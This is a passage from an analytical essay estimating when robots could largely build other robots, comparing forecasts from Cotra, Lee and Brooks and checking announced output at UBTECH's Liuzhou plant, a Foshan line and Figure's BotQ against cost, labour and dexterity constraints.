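A saving of 10 or 20% would help, but the industry needs a much larger one. Christian Jansen, another partner in McKinsey's interview, puts the parts and materials for a humanoid at more than $100,000 and thinks the cost has to fall at least fivefold, and probably tenfold, before companies adopt humanoids widely. That means a target of $10,000 to $20,000 for a $100,000 robot, and a 30% saving would only bring it down to $70,000.

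Automating actuator production also wouldn't close the price gap that worries the scenario's American officials. At one point Chinese actuators cost about a twentieth as much as American ones. If an American actuator costs $100 and a Chinese one $5, removing all $60 of labour still leaves a price of $40, eight times the Chinese price. The rest of the reduction would have to come from larger volumes, cheaper materials or subsidies.

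In the scenario, the price of a harmonic drive, a compact type of reducer, falls from $250 to $100 in China. Free robot labour would produce that 60% fall if human labour made up 60% of the cost. But Wright's law gives nearly the same fall without robot labour, since at the scenario's learning rate of 20%, four doublings of cumulative production bring the price down to about $102. So a fall this large in reducer prices over the next few years wouldn't by itself be evidence that robots have begun to make robots.

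The date of onset depends more on working hours than on money. If labour is as large a share of the cost of a robot's other parts as it is of its actuators, and everyone earns about the same, actuators account for 30 to 50% of the work of making a robot. Completely automating actuator production would let the same workforce make 1.4 to 2 times as many robots. This is a large one-time gain, and the scenario is right to look for it in actuators. For growth to keep accelerating after that, robots would also have to take over the work of making all the other parts and the materials.

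### Forecasts of adoption

Zina Cole, the third partner in McKinsey's interview, expects that robots won't work alongside people at scale for a long while, and that most of the growth will come between 2035 and 2040. She rejects the view that humanoids will fill warehouses by 2030. Kelkar expects robots and the AI that runs them to create at least a trillion dollars of economic value by 2040, mostly in manufacturing and logistics.

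These forecasts are about customers adopting robots, which could grow as Cole expects even if people still make nearly all the robots. She expects a wait because robots must first become safe, useful and affordable, and none of these reasons involves robots making robots. A boom in adoption might speed up the production loop, since sales to warehouses would fund robot factories and give manufacturers the experience that makes robots cheaper. It could also slow the loop for a while if warehouses outbid robot makers for the best machines.

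Even where the forecasts agree on dates, they differ on how large robotics will be. Jansen expects it to be an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars in 2040, about a tenth the size of the car industry. *Android Dreams* forecasts that AI-controlled robots will account for half of the world's GDP by 2045, which would be more than $50 trillion a year even if the world economy didn't grow. Sales of robots and the output of robots are different quantities, and one robot could produce many times its price. Still, it is hard to see how both forecasts could be right unless growth became explosive between 2040 and 2045. Jansen's figure fits a world in which the loop hasn't started by 2040 or has only just begun.

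Morgan Stanley predicts more than a billion humanoids by 2050, according to *They're coming for our bodies* (Shah, 2026). Digi24's *Secretele din spatele proiectului Optimus*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, gives a separate estimate of $7.5 trillion in yearly humanoid revenue by the same year. A billion humanoids in 2050 is a small fraction of the eight billion or more robots of all kinds that *Android Dreams* implies for 2045. With an onset in 2035, factories would have to build about 15 million robots a week on average to reach that total by 2045. With an onset in 2040, they would have to build about 31 million a week, so the later end of the scenario's range is hard to reconcile with its 2045 total.

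### Would better AI remove the delay?

Someone who accepts Cotra's or Binder's argument can object that the AI in this scenario should do more to shorten the delays. In the scenario, AI matches people at computer work by 2029, and two of the four causes of delay, organisation and factory design, are mostly computer work. Millions of AI engineers could redraw a factory's layout overnight and test thousands of versions in simulation. They could also write the contracts, plan the installation and train the managers. On this view, the scenario has human companies struggling through the 2030s without using the very capable AI available to them.

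The objection is a good one for those two causes, but how much time AI would save depends on whether the delays come one after another. Suppose a new robot factory takes three years to plan and organise, and the refinery that will supply it takes six years to open. If the refinery's backers wait for the factory's order, the whole process takes nine years, and AI that does the planning instantly cuts it to six. If both projects start on the same day, the process takes six years with or without AI. AI might also help with the refinery, by finding better ores or processes that need less of a scarce metal, but the refinery would still have to be built. Since the scenario attributes most of the delay to materials, faster planning could bring onset forward by a few years without shortening the delay to Cotra's lag.

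AI might also help robots gain skills sooner. The scenario assumes that robot companies spend years collecting video job by job before a general method arrives. In October 2026, Kai Williams described OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra as "shockingly good at robotics" in Understanding Robots (2026), a newsletter to which Lee also contributes. If general-purpose models can control robots well without years of special recordings, the second and third stages could happen at the same time, and robots would reach the mines and building sites sooner. That would reduce the scenario's main cause of delay. Robots would still have to learn to do this work reliably for months at a time, which is harder than doing it well in a test.

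### Research on schedule

Sceptics object to the other half of the timetable. The scenario needs at least four advances to arrive roughly on time: learning factory jobs from video, practising in world models accurate enough to be useful, long-term memory for AI systems, and training on video of every kind. If each had an independent 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all four doing so would be about 24%. They probably aren't independent, because progress in AI research generally would help all four, so the chance would be somewhat higher at the same odds. A delay in one would also not necessarily delay onset if materials were already holding it up.

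Learning from video looks like the most doubtful of the four for factory work. A recording shows where a worker's hand goes but not how hard it presses, and fitting a bearing depends heavily on force. In the Digi24 article, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, names robot hands, control, perception and coping with uncertainty as the research frontier. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) ties the speed of progress to good training data and to combining AI models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

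Experts disagree widely about how long this will take. In the podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave 2030 as his median for robots that run a household entirely on their own. That is earlier than in the scenario, where robots reach homes last. Two months later, Automate's *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems* (2025) presented Goldberg's reasons for thinking that personal humanoids may be decades away. *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, from GESDA, a science-policy foundation that surveys researchers on such questions, puts the major breakthroughs in robot hardware 15 years away. Counted from the scenario's publication, that would be 2040, about a decade after humanoids start working in factories in the scenario.

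The events of 2026 offer a first check on the schedule. The scenario's most definite prediction for the year is that an AI-controlled robot will replace a human job, starting with something like package sorting. Epoch AI finds that autonomous robots already move goods through warehouses reliably, which makes the prediction believable, though robots can do this work without anyone losing a job. Tesla is a poor test case. Fortune (2026) reports Elon Musk's claim that Optimus already does tasks in Tesla's factories on its own, but Digi24 reports that engineers usually controlled the robots remotely in public demonstrations and that some employees doubted they would be useful for industrial work.

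Investors have moved faster than they do in the scenario. There, the leading company raises $400 million after its robots prove capable, and later earns $100 million a year from package sorting alone. *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026) reports that Skild AI, a real company that makes software for controlling robots, raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 while disclosing revenue of only $30 million. It also reports that humanoids still cost $100,000 or more and can't yet do the jobs their makers promise. Those prices are consistent with the scenario, in which cheap, simple machines win the first jobs because humanoids cost four times as much.

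The data businesses the scenario predicted have begun to appear. The start-up behind Asimov's *On demand human intelligence for robots* pays people around the world to record themselves at home and at work, and sells the recordings to robotics companies. Another start-up, Rhoda AI, already trains robots by having a model predict what comes next in internet video, as its co-founder Andrew Wooten tells Koetsier in *Rhoda AI*. In the scenario, this method doesn't work until around 2031. Two start-ups trying an idea are weak evidence that it will work, but the research has at least not started late.

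Chinese production is also close to the predicted path. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that the Chinese maker AgiBot delivered its 10,000th robot in March and that Unitree plans to raise its capacity to 75,000 humanoids a year. He wrote the article with an AI assistant, so the numbers need some caution. Unitree's plan would come to about 1,400 a week, near the bottom of the "thousands per week" that the scenario predicts for its Chinese humanoid maker between 2027 and 2032. The article also reports that Chinese export limits on rare earths, the metals in the strongest motor magnets, delayed Optimus in spring 2026. That fits the scenario's emphasis on materials, although the cause was a government restricting supply rather than a shortage at the mines.

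American humanoid makers have mostly announced plans. Shah reports that Tesla has converted car assembly lines in Fremont, California, to make Optimus and wants to build a million a year. Musk says public sales will begin by the end of 2027. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout...* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, still only expected to move to large-scale humanoid production when it named a new chief executive in October 2026. In the scenario, an American company films factory workers and trains humanoids on their jobs from 2027. If that starts two years late, robots could still cover the tasks of robot manufacture by 2032, but fewer of them would be at work at that point, and onset would move towards 2040.

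## The case for several decades or longer

Timothy B. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10 to 20%. Dated from his 2026 debate with Cotra, his figures imply at least a 40% chance that it arrives between 2046 and 2076 and a 30 to 40% chance that it arrives later. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive by 2036.

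Lee's dates are for the strongest milestone, and he expects weaker ones much earlier. He also expects machines to do 95 to 99% of the work in many jobs, with a person doing the rest, and companies to expand production on that basis. If this happened throughout the robot supply chain, closure would reach at least 95%, and onset would come well before production could run without people. So Lee's figures don't directly contradict a forecast that robots will assemble robots in the 2030s. His arguments can still count against an early onset, some more strongly than others.

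### Sidewalk robots and driverless taxis

Lee distrusts early dates because he has reported on machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work so well that he wrote they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, since the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspects that the robots were held back by the engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to repair, the labour of maintaining them, and thin profit margins. Food delivery robots also save less labour than they seem to. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts at least three people in every delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes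 it out, and a remote operator who steps in when something goes wrong.

Driverless taxis have taken longer still. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the cars in the city. The taxis also rely on advice from remote staff and on gig workers, who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that during a power cut in December 2025, the cars sent requests for advice at dark traffic lights faster than staff could answer them, and stationary taxis blocked junctions.

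Cotra replies that self-driving cars lacked good enough AI, as she thinks humanoids do now. If so, most of the time since 1987 was spent waiting for better AI, and faster progress in AI would shorten the wait for robots. That doesn't explain why Waymo still needs years to expand now that its cars can drive. Lee says building factories and getting approval from regulators take time. Robots in a fenced-off part of a factory would avoid some of these delays because they don't share streets with the public. Collier also pointed out that automating a chip plant offers a much clearer profit than delivering lunches.

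Self-driving taxis are a better guide to how long it takes to remove the last few failures. Lee says that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99%, which meant cutting failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000. A robot factory can tolerate more mistakes than a taxi company can, since a robot that drops a screw can pick up another. But the factory would still need people to fix the mistakes the robots couldn't.

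### From a prototype to a hundred million robots

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. When Cotra raised her scenario of production doubling every year, he agreed that once such a trend has started, growth in production and falling costs are very predictable, although repairs remain a separate problem.

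Cotra and Lee are closer on this point than they seem. In the first row of the table below, yearly doubling from Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025 gives 100 million robots in 12 years and a billion in 15, which is within Lee's range. They disagree about whether those years have started. Cotra thinks the humanoids on sale today may have adequate bodies, while Lee is still waiting for the prototype. The AI civilisation Cotra has in mind would also need far fewer robots.

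| Growth from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 | 1 million made | 100 million made | 1 billion made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly production doubles every year | End of 2030 | 2037 | 2040 |
| Running total grows by 38% a year | 2038 | 2053 | 2060 |

The second row uses a growth rate from Brooks. Cumulative launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls very high for a complex technology. At that rate, the world would not have 100 million humanoids until the 2050s. But a rocket is a poor model for a machine that factories can make by the thousand, and humanoid production has recently grown much faster than 38% a year, though from a very low base. Still, Lee's 10 to 20 years depends heavily on keeping up a pace that complex hardware seldom sustains for long.

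### Repairs and durability

Lee considers repairs a bigger obstacle than manufacturing. He says a prototype costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, while a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. An article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, adds that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes, while workers also do jobs that take hours, such as rebuilding an engine. To do such a job, a robot must keep track of what it has already done and avoid breaking down before it finishes.

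Frequent repairs put human labour back into the production loop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot works at half human speed and breaks down every 100 hours, and that each repair takes a technician five hours. To replace 100 hours of human work, the robot runs for 200 hours and breaks down twice, so it saves 90 hours of labour. If it broke down every 20 hours, repairs would take 50 hours and it would save only 50.

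Cotra had no direct answer on repair costs in the debate. Her general view that software is the main problem helps a little, since better control could put less strain on the joints, and robots might eventually repair each other. One of the Sawyer robots that Brooks's former company sold to factories also suggests that robots can last. It had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, when its owner in Oregon shut it down in late 2025. Sawyer has no legs and its job was simpler than a general-purpose humanoid's, but much of the work in a robot factory doesn't require legs.

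Lee's doubts about durability are also why he gives a 10 to 20% chance to "never". A cut finger heals, and he knows of nothing in ordinary manufacturing that does the same. He compares the problem with building a bird. Aeroplanes are better than birds in some ways, but nobody is close to making a machine that flies on as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Robots made of steel and plastic might likewise always do some jobs worse than people. Lee doesn't rule out Cotra's alternative, partly biological machines, but he thinks such a new approach could take decades.

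### A person at every mine

Lee next considers jobs that are scattered around the world, such as those of miners, loggers, and people who climb telephone poles to replace cables or crawl under buildings to connect them. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but someone has to be there for the remaining 1%, and a person in Taiwan can't help at a mine in Chile. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people for the remaining odd jobs. Lee thought they would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

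Automating work spread across many small sites saves less labour than the percentage of work automated would imply, because a site can't employ a fraction of a worker. If machines took over 99% of the work at 1,000 small mines and quarries with five workers each, the remaining work would keep 50 people busy. But if every site needed someone present, 1,000 people would have to stay, and the original 5,000 workers could run only five times as many sites instead of a hundred times as many. Travelling repair crews and remotely operated robots would reduce the problem.

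Most of Lee's examples are more relevant to whether AI could be self-sufficient than to when robots will start building robots. AI systems that had lost all their human helpers would need another way to repair telephone lines, but a robot factory can rely on the telephone company. Mining is an exception, because building more robots requires more metal. The general-purpose robots that Cotra expects could also do this work, but they would have to be cheap enough to stand idle for part of the day.

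### What chip workers know

Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge isn't in any textbook.

Cotra again answers that AI would pick up this knowledge through training or experiment, and Lee allowed that by then some AI system might hold all the information the others need. His thought experiment applies better to self-sufficient AI than to onset, because onset would happen while the engineers were still at work and could answer questions or correct a robot's mistakes. Unwritten knowledge would then slow the training of robots in each plant, a much smaller problem than restarting an industry from its manuals.

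### Touch

The most detailed technical argument for a long wait concerns hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that skilled handling depends on a rich sense of touch, and that robot makers lack both the sensors and the data to teach robots this skill. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation and others to the tiny vibrations when an object starts to slip. In videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can still sense forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand.

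Humanoid makers hope that robots will learn dexterity from large amounts of data, as AI learned to recognise speech, label images and write. Brooks thinks they misread those earlier successes. Engineers could start with telephone speech, camera pictures and text, which people had long known how to record and send. Nobody has developed an equivalent way to record touch and play it back. When Brooks wrote the essay in September 2025, Figure and Tesla, two of the leading American humanoid makers, were planning to train their robots mainly on video.

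Brooks also doubts that developers are teaching robots the right thing. The usual method trains a robot to choose an action based on its current sensor readings. He thinks people often follow a plan made of smaller steps and use touch to adjust it as they go. If so, a robot would have to learn both the plan and how to adjust it.

Current training methods suit some tasks better than others. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that robots trained on human demonstrations are accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, which a robot can do with a simple gripper that opens and closes and a camera to check the result. Folding laundry, one of Binder's examples of recent progress, is therefore weak evidence that the same methods could seat a bearing or push in a connector.

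One reply is that robots could make up for missing touch with other sensors. Collier mentioned this in the debate, citing self-driving cars that add radar and lasers to cameras. When a reader suggested something similar under the essay, Brooks answered that he didn't object to such solutions and was arguing only that ordinary cameras wouldn't be enough, which is a much narrower claim. Research groups are already trying to collect better data. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove, so that a person moves the robot's fingers while sensors in those fingers record contact with the object.

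A roboticist who signs himself Oliver raised a more basic objection to the match video. He noted that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet found another way to light the match within about 20 seconds, and that with practice she might have become as quick as before. His group has built soft robot hands that adapt their shape to an object and handle it reliably without any sensing. He still agreed that touch would matter in the end and accepted Brooks's overall conclusion about humanoids.

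Language models are also an awkward precedent for Brooks's argument. He writes that almost everyone, himself included, expected a machine to need some experience of the world before it could use language well, and that expectation was wrong. AI might also be able to do without touch, but robot data is scarce, which makes that harder than it was for language. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* attributes the shortage of general-purpose robots to a lack of physical intuition, which people learn from experience, rather than a lack of hardware. That supports Cotra's view that brains are the problem, but it leaves open whether a robot can acquire this intuition without a sense of touch.

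Simple grippers may be enough for much factory work. Industry has used grippers with two parallel fingers since the 1960s, and suction cups are now common in packing. Packaging companies have changed their plastics so that bags don't tear under suction. Robot makers could similarly redesign their robots to use connectors that a two-fingered gripper can push into place. Lee also conceded that large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone had fitted bigger knobs to the machines they operate.

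Brooks's dates are also nearer than his tone suggests. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that within decades humanoids will do people's manual jobs just as well and for less money. But in 2018 he forecast that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He expects hands in commercial use to remain "pathetic" next to human ones through 2036, although they may improve markedly. None of this rules out an onset between 2035 and 2040 if the work suits simpler grippers. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it isn't building humanoids.

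### Machines that do 90% of the job

Lee says that for most tasks, a simpler robot can already do 90% of the work, and is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. A person only has to set a box of parts beside it. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The question is really just how long it will take* that industrial robots built for a single task also reach a speed and precision that are hard for humanoids and people to match.

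On this view, people and robots remain complements, so more robots make the remaining human work more valuable. A company that wants more output buys another fixed arm and hires another person to feed it. General-purpose robots compete only for the leftover 10% of the job, which is often the most awkward part and may be worth too little to pay for a humanoid. If few companies buy these robots, their makers can't bring down the price through large production runs.

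This is a serious problem for forecasts that depend on humanoids, but less serious for the production loop. Closure includes the work of every kind of machine, so fixed arms, carts and machine tools could in principle raise it to 90% without humanoids. Cotra similarly said that specialised robots might account for much of the fall in the number of people AI depends on, even if the last jobs needed humanoids or something more exotic.

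Specialised machines have a weakness as a route to the production loop, because someone has to design each one. Freitas and Merkle found in 2004 that most robotic assembly processes suited only one product and that engineers had to develop and debug them individually. A company that wants to make a new actuator may therefore need months of engineering before its robots can start. AI could do most of this work on a computer, and if it did, the lack of demand for humanoids would matter less.

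Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be an early sign that he is wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. If companies start putting humanoids into a growing share of jobs, he could see that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. If robotics advances quickly but factories make very few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role.

### Fifty years of forecasts

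The self-reproducing factory has been a goal since at least 1973, when Japan began its study of unmanned manufacturing. By 1980, three government research institutes and twenty companies were working on the study's proposed methods, but no self-reproducing factory followed. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle still described a factory that makes and assembles all its own parts only as a possible end result of automation.

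The planners got some of what they wanted, mostly in machining. In 2002 Fanuc announced a robot cell that could machine parts for 72 hours with nobody present. Haas Automation, an American maker of machine tools, ran its machine shop almost unattended on the second shift but assembled its products on a single shift. Automation was also partial in other industries. Nissan said in 1980 that machines did 96% of body assembly at its Zama plant, but body assembly is only one stage in making a car.

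How much this record counts against today's forecasts depends on why the earlier plans failed. They failed partly because programming every movement in advance took too much work. Robots that learn could remove that work, so on this point the 1970s are a poor guide to the 2030s. Money was another reason, as at Fanuc's first robot-making plant, and learning helps with that only if the robots cost less than the people they replace. The more recent examples of Lee's delivery robots and Waymo's taxis suggest that better software doesn't remove delays from maintenance, thin margins and rare failures.

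When a reader suggested to Brooks that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, he replied that people had thought their own time was different in all his earlier examples too. That is a fair warning, but it would apply equally to a technology that really was about to spread faster. His record gives the warning some weight, because by his own scoring the forecasts he published in 2018 have turned out slightly too optimistic overall, although he thinks many readers found them very pessimistic at the time. The growth in Falcon 9 launches was an exception that surprised him.

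A rule of thumb for rough odds is that if people have pursued a goal for *t* years without success, the chance that they will go another *T* years without it is *t*/(*t* + *T*). Counting from 1973, *t* is 53, so the chance of a self-reproducing factory is about 16% within ten years and 27% within 20, and the median wait is 53 years. That median is close to Lee's, but his "under 10%" for the next 20 years is well below 27%, partly because self-sufficient AI is a harder goal than a factory that copies itself. The rule also doesn't account for changes in robotics since 1973, so anyone who thinks that learning removes the main obstacle should give higher odds.

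## What robots do in robot factories today

UBTECH, a Shenzhen humanoid maker, started production at a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026 and announced that robots there were building robots. The humanoids at Liuzhou mainly move parts around, and people still do much of the assembly. Other humanoid factories are not much further along, as far as their owners have described them. If robots did most of the work at Liuzhou, the robot production loop might already have begun, and forecasts that put its start in the 2030s would be too late.

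### Inside the Liuzhou plant

The plant makes two families of industrial robots, the two-legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr. According to 张 and 刘 (2026), in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*, two Cruzr models take boxes off pallets, stack them, and load and carry parts. Their 3D cameras help them handle shifted boxes and unusually shaped piles.

Final assembly uses worktables instead of a fixed conveyor line. Each table turns through 360 degrees, so an unfinished robot can stay in one place while work goes on from every side. The equipment includes driverless carts, collaborative arms (robot arms that can operate safely next to people) and power-assist manipulators, which carry the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into position. The Chinese term for these manipulators and the English version in Global Times' *'Robots building robots'* both refer to a lifting aid, although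 the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita calls them remote manipulators, which suggests operators at a distance.

Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types. Automated stations supply the screws, set the torque, tighten them and record the result, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). This may be the largest assembly task that machines have taken over at Liuzhou. Every finished robot then goes through more than four hours of testing and an inspection of its outer surfaces in a brightly lit tunnel.

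Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the robots work alongside human staff. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* adds that no humanoid there assembles another from start to finish, and that special-purpose machines, collaborative arms and people do much of the precise work. All these outlets seem to get their facts from UBTECH. The company's announcement, as reported by Global Times and by 张 and 刘, gives neither the number of workers nor the hours of labour per robot.

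The slogan is true in the narrow sense that the plant makes Cruzrs and Cruzrs work in it. Rzeczpospolita greatly exaggerates when it writes that machines are entering a cycle of self-replication. Liuzhou has reached the carrying milestone and part of the assembly milestone, which adds little to closure. In the earlier example, a robot took 100 hours of human labour, ten of them in final assembly. If fetching and lifting took two of those ten hours and Cruzrs did all of it, the same workforce could make 100/98 times as many robots, or about 2% more. If the screwdriving stations saved another three hours, the total gain would be about 5%.

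Fanuc had already gone further by 1998, when a two-armed robot in its plant was assembling smaller robots. But industrial arms are easier to assemble than humanoids. A typical arm has six joints, while a humanoid contains 40 to 50 motors or more, according to a steel engineer interviewed in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026). Each extra joint adds wiring and calibration. Humanoid designs also change quickly, which 张 and 刘 list among the difficulties of mass production. A machine set up to assemble one year's shoulder may not be able to assemble the next year's, while a person can switch after some training.

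Most robot parts are made outside the robot factories. Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* describes suppliers that started out making vacuum-cleaner motors and heated towel rails and now make motors for robot hands and structural parts for joints. People's Daily Online found a woman in a Shanghai garment workshop sewing the protective covering of a humanoid.

Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots for its chip plants, and UBTECH uses Texas Instruments components in its robots, according to the China research institute MERICS. If Walkers eventually took over a substantial share of the work in those plants, they would be helping to make parts for later Walkers. So far, though, MERICS finds that UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies have been limited to pilots and tests.

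### Minutes per robot, hours of labour per robot

The most widely repeated fact about Liuzhou is that a robot comes off the line every ten minutes. That is the interval between finished robots, not the time it takes to build one. Testing alone takes four hours per robot, so at full pace at least 24 robots would be in testing at any moment.

The ten-minute pace is also a design figure. UBTECH and Siemens built a digital copy of the plant and used it to check that parts would arrive fast enough. According to Le Fil Robotique, the evidence for the pace is this simulation and the plant's very recent start-up. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) says only that a robot "can" roll off the line every ten minutes.

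To learn anything about the production loop from the pace of a line, one also has to know how many people work on it:

labour hours per robot = people on the line × hours between finished robots

At the announced pace of one robot every ten minutes, a line with 60 people would use ten hours of labour per robot, and a line with 600 would use 100 hours.

A plant in Foshan, also in southern China, relies on people to assemble humanoid robots. Leju Robotics, which designs the robots, runs it jointly with the manufacturer Dongfang Precision. Fox News reports that the line finishes a robot every 30 minutes, and that each robot goes through 24 assembly stages and 77 inspections. Driverless carts deliver the parts on preset routes, but a worker first has to collect them from a storage cabinet, which checks the worker's identity and weighs what is taken out. Technicians then assemble the arms, legs,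 torso and head at separate stations, with help from automated equipment. People's Daily Online reports that, at the end, a technician gives each robot a firm push to test its balance.

If each of the 24 stages needed one person for the full 30 minutes, assembly would take 12 hours of labour. Some stages may need two people and others none, and inspections would add to the total. People still work on the line partly because each model needs its own calibration. Li Deping, an AI researcher at Jinan University, attributes this to a lack of common component standards.

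Figure has published more about its production than most of its competitors. Figure's *BotQ* announced a factory whose first line would be able to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and heise online's *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots* described the plan as a largely automated process. In spring 2026 Figure said it had gone from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. KultureGeek's *Figure AI produit désormais un robot humanoïde par heure* quotes the company's more exact wording, which was that it had *demonstrated* a cycle time of one robot an hour.

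Figure made fewer than the 168 robots a week that continuous production at one an hour would yield. It planned to make 55 in the week of the announcement, according to DonanımHaber's *Figure AI, saat başı 1 insansı robot üretmeye başladı*. It had made about 350 by then, and its chief executive announced the 1,000th on 23 July, AlgeriaTech reports. If those numbers are right, Figure averaged a little over 50 robots a week for the next three months. The rapid increase before the announcement had stopped, at least for a while.

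The table compares the three plants' announced figures. The last column applies the formula to a line with 100 workers, a number chosen only for comparison.

| Plant | Planned robots a year | Announced interval | Running time needed each year | Labour per robot with 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | 10,000 | 10 minutes | 1,667 hours | 17 hours |
| Leju and Dongfang, Foshan | 10,000 | 30 minutes | 5,000 hours | 50 hours |
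| Figure, BotQ | 12,000 | 1 hour | 12,000 hours | 100 hours |

Liuzhou and Foshan each have a planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year, although Liuzhou is supposed to be three times as fast. Liuzhou could reach that number with a single daily shift, while Foshan would need to run for about 20 hours each working day. Figure's numbers are inconsistent. A year has 8,760 hours, so to make 12,000 robots, one line would have to finish a robot about every 44 minutes without stopping.

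BotQ has more than 150 workstations, some on separate lines for important modules. If one person staffed each station and the factory made one robot an hour, each robot would take more than 150 hours of labour. Figure may well need fewer people, but neither its pace nor its number of workstations shows how much of the work robots do.

Figure did cut the work in another way, by changing how it makes parts. El Español's *Estados Unidos marca las normas* (2026) reports that parts of the previous model took a week to make on computer-controlled cutting machines. The same kinds of parts for the current model take less than 20 seconds with injection moulding and die casting. Ordinary manufacturing engineering like this can save far more labour than a humanoid that carries boxes.

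Orders may limit output more than capacity does in the next year or two. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo, but only 921 were full-size, the closest match to what Liuzhou makes. At that rate, UBTECH would sell fewer than 2,000 full-size robots a year, while its nominal capacity at one site is now more than 10,000. But full-size sales were about 20 times as high as a year earlier, so the gap could close soon. If it doesn't, faster production would only fill the warehouse. Global Times reports that it has room for 112 robots, which is less than 19 hours of output at one robot every ten minutes.

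### Announced work and observed work

What a company announces can differ greatly from what a visitor would see. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was already doing complete operations for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a Figure robot had worked in the South Carolina plant only outside production hours, practising picking up parts and putting them in place. It then moved to live production, still as a single robot doing the same limited job.

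Tesla's claim that Optimus already works in its factories needs similar care, because the robots were reportedly controlled remotely at public demonstrations. The converted car lines in Fremont show that Tesla is spending money on production, but not that Optimus will work on those lines. At least one competitor, UBTECH, takes the possibility seriously. TechSpot quotes its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, suggesting that the Chinese carmaker BYD might fall behind if Tesla could use its own humanoids in manufacturing.

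Apptronik, an American company, plans to have the contract manufacturer Jabil build its humanoid, Apollo, and also use Apollos in its own plants, which would create a small production loop if it worked. Apollo's work for customers so far is a long way from building another Apollo. Mercedes-Benz is testing it for moving components and for simple quality checks, and keeps it away from the main assembly of cars, according to an article that Le Fil Robotique summarises. At a warehouse for the clothing brand Spanx, Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, lifts bins off mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. According to the same article, no humanoid yet moves on its own among dozens of different workstations.

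Carrying boxes is a sensible place to start because a box can sit a few centimetres out of place without harm, and a robot that drops one can usually try again. Fitting a bearing or connecting a cable requires much more precision and depends more on touch, which Brooks thinks robots lack. Success with boxes is therefore only modest evidence that the same robots will soon do assembly.

### Half as fast as a person

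UBTECH's estimates of its robots' speed are unusually frank for a robot maker. In January 2026 it said the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS, and TechSpot gives the range as 30 to 50%. *화웨이 잠시 비켜! 선전의 새 간판기업 유비테크* reports that in October a guide in UBTECH's showroom told Korean visitors the figure was about 30 to 40% and that the robot might match people in three to five years. These are rough figures from different people, so the small drop isn't meaningful, but they give no sign of a large improvement during the year either.

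How much a robot's slowness matters depends on the job. A Walker S2 can change its own battery, and if it worked 20 hours a day at 35% of human speed, it would do seven hours' worth of human work, nearly a full shift. That could be good enough for carrying boxes overnight. On an assembly line, each station has to finish before the next unit arrives, so the company would need three slow robots to replace one person, and space for all of them.

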